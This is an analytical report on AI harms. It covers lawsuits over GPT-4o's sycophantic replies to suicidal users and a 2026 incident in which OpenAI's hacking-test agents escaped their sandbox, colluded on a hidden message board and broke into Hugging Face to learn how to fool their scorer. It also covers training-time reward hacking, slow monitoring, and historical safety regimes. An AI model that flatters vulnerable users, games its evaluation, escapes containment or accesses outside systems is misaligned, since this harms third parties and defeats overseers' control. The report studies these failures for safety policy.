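There is good evidence that OpenAI rushed its tests in May 2024, but it is much less clear that more time would have caught the fault the families describe. The rushed tests were meant to detect catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Another month of them might not have revealed how GPT-4o treated a lonely teenager over several months.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, because the effect of safety training can fade as the exchange grows. Testers might have found this problem by simulating long conversations with a person in distress. A later launch would have given them more time for such a test, but nobody has shown that OpenAI planned one and dropped it. Nearly a year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI's release process still had no test for sycophancy.

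The Raines also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on testing. In an amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI twice loosened its rules on conversations about suicide so that the model would keep talking instead of refusing. If that is right, the company made a poor design choice, perhaps to keep users engaged, and longer tests would have helped only if the results had led it to reverse that choice.

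The April 2025 update, the fault OpenAI has admitted most fully, can't directly explain the five deaths in the original request. Adam Raine died two weeks before it, and the other four people died that summer, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The plaintiffs' case doesn't depend on the update, because they say GPT-4o was too agreeable throughout. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, partly supports them. It notes that reports of ChatGPT reinforcing delusions had begun before the update made the problem much worse.

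The hardest question is whether the conversations caused the deaths. After the Uber crash, engineers could simulate what would have happened if the car had braked. The ChatGPT logs may be just as detailed, but nobody can simulate how months of a person's life would have gone without the chatbot. A jury may still decide that the chatbot contributed to a death, which is a weaker claim than saying it was the only cause.

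### Harm that doesn't look like an accident

Little can be learned from national suicide figures about whether ChatGPT causes suicides. The plaintiffs' lawyers put its American users at 67.7 million a week in August 2025. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if users resemble the rest of the population, roughly 9,500 of them would do so even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised their rate by 1 per cent, about 95 more would die each year. That is more than twice the number killed in the Hindenburg fire, but the national total of about 49,000 often changes by more than that from one year to the next. ChatGPT may also prevent some suicides, which couldn't be detected from these figures either.

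OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These people may be in distress, but ChatGPT did not necessarily cause it, and many of them probably felt that way before they used it. The figures show how many people a small change in the model's behaviour could affect.

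Police usually reach a fatal car crash within minutes, and federal investigators also examined the Uber crash. A suicide usually looks like a private tragedy, and relatives may not learn about the person's conversations with a chatbot until they search a phone. Journalists and lawyers did much of the work of connecting the cases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an early attempt to describe what had happened, responded to a newspaper article about users whom the chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

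Barrat expected people to suffer from AI mistakes well before they understood the cause. If the families are right, GPT-4o fits that forecast better than the Uber crash does, because investigators could explain the crash in detail. It also fits his view that accidents would come before control, since OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House to test its models was voluntary. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their own policies. Even if every claim over a death succeeds, the harm is below this report's threshold for a catastrophe.

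Many customers liked the fault, so they did not reliably punish it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days and kept it in the consumer app until 13 February 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless companies to suffer in the market, but that requires customers to recognise a dangerous product and want a safer one.

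### What OpenAI changed

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when user tests looked good. It later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. These changes address the failure better than a longer testing period would have, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has passed.

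Other safeguards followed over the next year or so:

- Reminders to take a break came in August 2025.
- Parental controls came that September. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress.
- Age prediction began in January 2026. Software estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18, and applies stricter settings if they seem to be.
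- ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger protections, came in August 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the mental health topics they assessed. The result suggests that the model's answers improved, but it doesn't measure what happens to users, and OpenAI chose both the test and the standard.

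One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the app and introduced parental controls and age prediction. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claims that ChatGPT had information showing his age, that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI warned nobody in the 23 days before he died. These claims are unproven. Parental alerts work only if a parent has already linked an account, so they don't protect a teenager whose family hasn't linked one because they don't know anything is wrong.

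## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private code and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI did not realise they had done it until a week after the break-in ended. The harm was more direct than in the lawsuits against OpenAI, where families have to show that a chatbot's words contributed to a death.

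Most of the public evidence comes from two accounts of 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

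### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is shown a software flaw and must build a working attack that uses it. A successful attack uncovers a secret code, called a flag, which the agent submits as proof. OpenAI uses tests like this to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the model's full ability, it turns off the filters that normally block help with hacking. It runs the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from everything else.

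The accident therefore happened during safety work, which complicates Barrat's argument. A developer that skipped the test would have avoided this accident, but would also have known less about its models. OpenAI did not take enough care in containing and monitoring the test.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran on a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking filters turned off.

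Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent can't be done in the intended way. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, which is more than the number unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models have passed some tasks by another route. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents were also more likely to join in if OpenAI gave them longer to work, and it gave some of them far longer than its customers can buy.

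### What the agents did

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had found an improvised message board on an internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A few assigned tasks to the others, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group.

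The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and concluded that the agents already had the answers, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. This explanation is better because it accounts for why the agents carried on after they had the flags.

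The agents attacked another company to get around a check that, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer did not make. They could have handed in their flags for full marks.

Their reasoning also shows that they judged the attack to be unethical and outside the task, but joined in because it would help the group. OpenAI traced this partly to the rewards it gave in training. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through a page that offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the computer behind the page, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the research model.

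Some of the findings about motive are provisional. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their text. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

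### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and found the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the internal service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, installed a rebuilt version with new restrictions, and told the maker about the flaw.

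At that point the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's report as an admission that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

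The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out those that were still active. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected other agents attacking the company's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, which is how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI stopped the test that day and announced its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

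### The damage

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers (running copies of a program) that process datasets on Hugging Face's live site. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also altered one private collection, but the change never reached the live site. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that appeared connected to ExploitGym or a similar test.

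The agents also misused customer accounts at two other companies. The agents that set off the alarm on 19 July had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research computing. OpenAI said none of this affected its own customers' data.

The break-in was an accident, but far from a catastrophic one. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the main harms were probably the loss of confidential material and the work of replacing credentials and rebuilding systems.

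### Other incidents

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and that a harmful software package published by one model had run on 15 systems.

Another OpenAI agent got past controls on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported no sign of patient records among them. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, November 2026) mentioned a case in which an agent altered a third party's database. Altering data is more worrying than copying files because people may keep relying on false data.

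| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Made public | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | By 26 May | Around 26 May, by one OpenAI team | August | Use of other people's Hugging Face accounts |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 to 13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Theft of private code, credentials and some data |
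| Anthropic's security tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Three organisations breached; harmful package ran on 15 systems |
| Medicare statistics portal | By September | By September | By September | Access to non-public files |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | By 25 September | None reported |

These incidents are probably a small part of the total. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his complaint says the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made 27 of them public, according to IBTimes UK. The higher figure includes events far less serious than the Hugging Face attack, and no court has tested it. The complaint also mentions access to government databases holding sensitive health information. If this means the Medicare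 portal, the description fits the kind of information a health agency keeps, but it sounds worse than what the agent is known to have read.

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, had counted 59 public incidents of agents doing unintended harm by 30 October. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reported that companies disclosed incidents a median of 70 days after an agent's first harmful action, and fully explained the cause in only 24 per cent of cases. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in ten days after it began, which was quick by comparison. But Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet for long.

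Break-ins that people deliberately carry out with agents are a separate category. On 30 October, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, disclosed that an outsider had used agents to get into its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*.

### Why OpenAI was slow to stop it

OpenAI gave several organisational reasons. It already used software to read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly when its own staff used models to write code, not during research tests. The agents' behaviour also did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Since July it has promised to decide which teams must respond to such behaviour and who has the authority to stop a test. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging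 Face* that OpenAI had still not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw, which makes a badly worded instruction an unlikely cause.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the missing safety work would probably have caught the fault, which is the second step in Barrat's argument. But OpenAI was judging its own software with hindsight. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

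The incident of 20 September came less than four weeks after OpenAI published those rules. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened. OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models. If the complaint is right, the company had become much faster at detecting such behaviour but was still slow to stop it.

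### Whether competition played a part

OpenAI did not blame a deadline or a rival in its report. Wijk and colleagues had little opportunity to look for either, because the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI covered the models, the agents' behaviour and the test, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. After the Uber crash, by contrast, the NTSB chose its own questions and criticised how Uber managed safety. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. Such investigations could still leave out the developer's timetable.

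OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after staff had found agents in control of an internal service. That looks hasty in hindsight, but OpenAI gave no reason for the timing, and its staff may have thought they had fixed the problem.

California's is the only official statement that points to the speed of AI development as a cause. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of testing increasingly powerful models despite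 evidence that it could not contain them (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

Bonta's statement is one side's accusation in a lawsuit, and he does not claim that a particular competitor made OpenAI hurry. A company can put growth ahead of safety without being in a race. Internal emails about the June and July decisions would be much better evidence, but the state complains that OpenAI has so far handed over little beyond blog posts, public information and redacted correspondence.

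OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Incidents at other companies partly support him. Anthropic had its three break-ins, and Meta and Google have had cases involving Irregular, a security contractor. In October the AI company Cohere said that an Alibaba model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. This case is weaker evidence, because Cohere reported only an attempt and competes with Alibaba.

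If every leading company has the problem, the cause may be that nobody yet knows how to train reliable agents, or that the companies are all in a hurry. The incidents don't show which explanation is right, because there is no leading laboratory without rivals to compare these companies with. The race experiment couldn't isolate the effect of competition for the same reason.

### Was it a normal accident?

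OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident, and the attack's complexity fits that idea well. Persistence and the ability to work with others are useful in an agent, and turning off the filters makes a test more accurate. The internal service was partly a precaution, supplying agents with software so they would not have to fetch it from the internet. Together, these choices produced hundreds of agents that kept trying, had no legitimate way to succeed, and could find one another through the shared service. Perrow warned that safety devices can create new interactions, as the service did here.

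His second condition, tight coupling, fits only the last stage. Once agents could run commands at Hugging Face, they gained administrator-level access in several parts of its systems in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. But OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first sightings in May and the break-in, and its staff could have stopped the tests at any time, which isn't possible in a tightly coupled system. The decision in June is closer to what Vaughan found at NASA, because staff saw agents breaking the rules, found an explanation and let them continue. But one such decision is much less than the years of drift she described.

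Perrow's theory also treats a combination of faults as bad luck, but these agents, unlike valves and pumps, were constantly searching for weaknesses. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If a company runs 30,000 of them independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent, and the others can then copy its method if they share a message board. A combination of faults that would be rare in a power station may be close to certain in a large test of agents, so OpenAI's word "rare" is misleading.

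### From small accidents to catastrophic ones

The incidents of 2026 show that agents can harm outsiders without their developers intending it. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because large accidents often have different causes from small ones. BP's oil refinery at Texas City had an improving record on personal injuries when an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Better protection against falls and cuts had done nothing to prevent an explosion. Similarly, the number of minor break-ins by agents does not show whether a disaster is coming.

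The numbers also can't establish how likely such an incident is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose OpenAI did lose control of its agents 80 times, with no catastrophe. If the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, that record would be statistically compatible with any risk from zero to 3.7 per cent per incident.

For a similar attack to become catastrophic, agents would have to reach a system that lives depend on, such as a power grid's controls, and do something destructive there faster than anyone could stop them or repair the damage. The July attack is good evidence that a developer can be slow to notice, but weaker evidence that agents could reach a power grid, because Hugging Face's site processes files uploaded by strangers, which gives an attacker an opening that a well-run control room should not have.

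Some people think the alarm is overstated. OpenAI had told the models to hack, with their usual safeguards off, and the models were looking for information about a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. In its complaint, California also dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, but only to argue that OpenAI was careless in an ordinary way. On this view, the remedy is better computer security, which companies already know a good deal about.

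OpenAI also says that, in its own preliminary tests, the instructions and software around its public products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Even if that reduction had applied in July, about seven of the 700 agents would still have joined the attack, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that let the others start.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and there is a strong case that it was a near miss as well as an accident. The agents could have done much more damage with the access they had. They had altered Hugging Face's private code, and many developers build their products on models they download from the site, so a harmful change that reached the live system could have spread widely. The attack lost most of its strength around 1.30 am on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators,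 stopped running at once. This didn't happen because anyone had noticed the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut the agents down, but they don't know what it was.

The disagreement is largely about whether agents with this much access would ever use it destructively. In July the agents had no reason to, since wrecking Hugging Face would not have helped them pass a test. The scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

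## Recombinant DNA in 1975 and nuclear power after 1979

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot, but a warning helps only if people act on it. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists limited their own research on recombinant DNA before any accident had happened. American electricity companies began to police each other's nuclear plants only after a reactor partly melted down in 1979.

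### A halt before any known harm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

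Over the next two years, a newly isolated enzyme made it much easier to splice DNA. Researchers at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In a letter published in July 1974, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

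About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. On the third evening, lawyers told them about negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their laboratories. The organisers wrote a draft agreement overnight, and the meeting approved it the next day with only four or five votes against. One was from James Watson, who had helped start the halt but now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

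The agreement let most experiments resume under conditions. Its main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
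| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus genes into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Some work with disease-causing organisms | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, bacteria that rigorous tests show can't spread |
| Too high for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | Postpone the experiment |

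The weakened bacteria were a second barrier in case the first failed. Biologists could breed strains that died outside the laboratory, so a spill would not necessarily become an outbreak. Berg and colleagues admitted that their first estimates of risk would be partly intuitive, so they wanted standards that started strict and were revised as evidence came in.

### Why the biologists complied

The day after the conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. NIH released detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976, effective immediately for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). A researcher who ignored them could lose their funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the work they funded.

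Control over private companies was weaker. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that federal agencies used their existing powers to make the few private laboratories comply. But the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the guidelines were not law and that agencies enforced them through federal funding. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. Many companies voluntarily submitted their work for NIH approval.

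It also helped that the field was small enough for Berg to bring many of its leading scientists together in one room. They still competed, sometimes fiercely. Watson once threatened to force a younger scientist, Andrew Lewis, to hand over samples of hybrid viruses that Lewis considered hazardous. NIH later made outside researchers sign an agreement on precautions before receiving such viruses, and according to Fredrickson a number of them broke it. But biologists who waited usually risked losing credit for a discovery rather than losing a company.

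Most of the participants didn't know that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on a basic gene-splicing technique. Berg learned of it a few weeks before the conference and was horrified, according to Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. An organiser kept the application secret because the news would probably have wrecked the meeting, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025). The patents eventually earned about $255 million. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976, so if the same scientists had met three years later, some of them would have been voting on rules for their own businesses.

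The scientists also feared that the government would act if they didn't. Michigan Public (2025) reported that one of the lawyers recalled warning them that "there would be others who would step in" with less knowledge and less sympathy for their work. Their voluntary restraint was therefore backed by the threat of legislation, though Congress never passed any.

Asilomar is good evidence that a field can adopt controls before an accident, but it's much harder to show that those controls prevented a disaster. NIH relaxed the rules in January 1979 after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm, and the National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research produced no accidental new epidemic germ. The original danger was probably smaller than the scientists had feared.

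### What Asilomar left out

On the third morning, the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that included working geneticists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the halt should continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter at the conference.

The Asilomar organisers had kept the agenda narrow. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who thinks they had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses to win support for voluntary controls run by NIH. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it. Rules on laboratory containment could not stop scientists who intended to make weapons.

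The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH both funded and regulated the research. The quarrel then spread to the public, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings about experiments at local universities and set up its own committee to review them. NIH added lay members to its advisory committee in 1978. Fredrickson, then NIH's director, had doubted that they would understand the science but later thought they had eased the political tension.

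These criticisms have merit, but the narrow agenda is probably one reason the meeting reached agreement in four days. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes the meeting's main legacy as the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any particular rule. Self-governance is riskier in AI, where the people setting the rules may own shares in the companies that must follow them.

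### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Believing the reactor held too much water, they cut back its emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Perrow built much of his theory of normal accidents on this case.

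Little radiation escaped, and nobody is known to have died from it. Opening a joint hearing of the U.S. Congress, Senator Gary Hart still called the accident the most serious in the history of the American nuclear power programme. The plant already had a licence and a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the reforms that followed strengthened a system of control that had failed, whereas the biologists had created a new one.

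Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had warned his colleagues about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Before the end of 1979, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety alongside the government (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the classic account of how it worked. The utilities were hostages in the sense that each company's investment depended on how safely the worst one operated, since another meltdown anywhere might lead the public and the government to close every plant in the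 country.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including staff from other utilities. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. A chief executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face colleagues who know an accident there could ruin them too. INPO has a staff of 300, with about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

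Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Three Mile Island had shown that owners needed more cover, since the clean-up cost about $1 billion and the plant's property insurance paid only $300 million.

Peer pressure sometimes failed until the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it in 1987, partly because operators were sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO's president sent the plant's owner a damning letter about its senior managers, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The letter had much more influence with the plant already closed and losing money.

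### How much of the improvement was due to INPO?

American plants ran better after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Plants produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Rees, who conducted more than a hundred interviews, described safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change.

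Figures for common problems can improve without any fall in the risk of a disaster, as happened at BP's Texas City refinery. The record on meltdowns is encouraging but limited. American reactors have run for roughly 4,700 reactor-years since the 1979 accident without another meltdown, after fewer than 500 reactor-years before it. If the rate had stayed at one in 500, about nine more would have happened. But a single accident is a poor basis for estimating the earlier rate, so luck may explain part of the difference.

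Several things besides INPO changed after the accident. The NRC stationed at least two of its inspectors at every plant and began to calculate the probability of particular failures, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The history paper *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* gives federal reforms much of the credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* starts the story earlier, with protesters who learned enough engineering to identify faults in particular plants. Operators also gained experience. INPO and the NRC changed their approach to every plant at about the same time, so there are no unaffected plants to use for comparison.

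Competition may have helped later. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that these reactors' operating performance improved by about 10 per cent, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns. Catherine Hausman (2014) found no evidence that their safety got worse. Owners earn nothing from a reactor while it is shut, so they had a financial reason to prevent the faults that stop it.

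INPO and the NRC both missed a serious danger at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that found the hole, and the agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC did this largely to save the company money.

### Reporting a near miss

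Airlines had a communication failure much like the one before Three Mile Island. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the United crew told their company, which warned its own pilots. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* adds that nobody told the other airlines.

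The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response, and NASA has run it since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report dangerous events, including their own part in them. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The FAA promises not to penalise people for unintentionally breaking the rules if they report it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

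NASA was a good choice because it could not punish pilots. AOPA, the American association of private pilots and aircraft owners, describes NASA as a buffer between the people who report mistakes and the agency that enforces the rules. A near miss leaves no wreckage, so the person who made the mistake may be the only one who knows about it. If they expect to lose their licence, their safest choice is to say nothing. When the FAA proposed narrowing the protection in 1979, the head of the pilots' association told Congress it would be "a return to ignorance".

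Safety reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to older figures in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The rise is due more to greater willingness to report than to greater danger in the air. Airlines also run their own reporting programs with the FAA, whose *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators.

A similar system might have helped in 2026, when OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A confidential alert could have prompted other companies, which were testing similar agents in similar sandboxes, to check theirs. It would not have made OpenAI's managers act, since they already had the information.

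### Conditions in AI

The table compares the conditions that helped these earlier arrangements with the position of frontier AI developers in 2026.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Few organisations can do the work | Recombinant DNA, nuclear power | Mostly, though others are close behind |
| A public funder can withdraw the money | Recombinant DNA | No |
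| Little money is at stake yet | Recombinant DNA | No |
| Experts agree on how to contain the danger | Recombinant DNA, mostly | Partly; agents have escaped from sandboxes |
| Members can share safety methods without losing customers | Nuclear power in 1979 | Partly; some methods reveal commercial secrets |
| One member's accident threatens all of them | Nuclear power | Partly |
| A regulator can close a dangerous operation | Nuclear power, aviation | Not through a licence in the United States |
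| Insurance costs depend on inspections | Nuclear power | No industry-wide scheme |
| People can report mistakes safely to a neutral body | Aviation | Partly; some laws protect whistleblowers |

The biggest difference from INPO is that AI companies compete with each other. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could point out faults at another without helping a competitor. An engineer from Anthropic who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth a great deal of money. Independent inspectors could reduce this problem, but they would have less authority than people who run such systems themselves.

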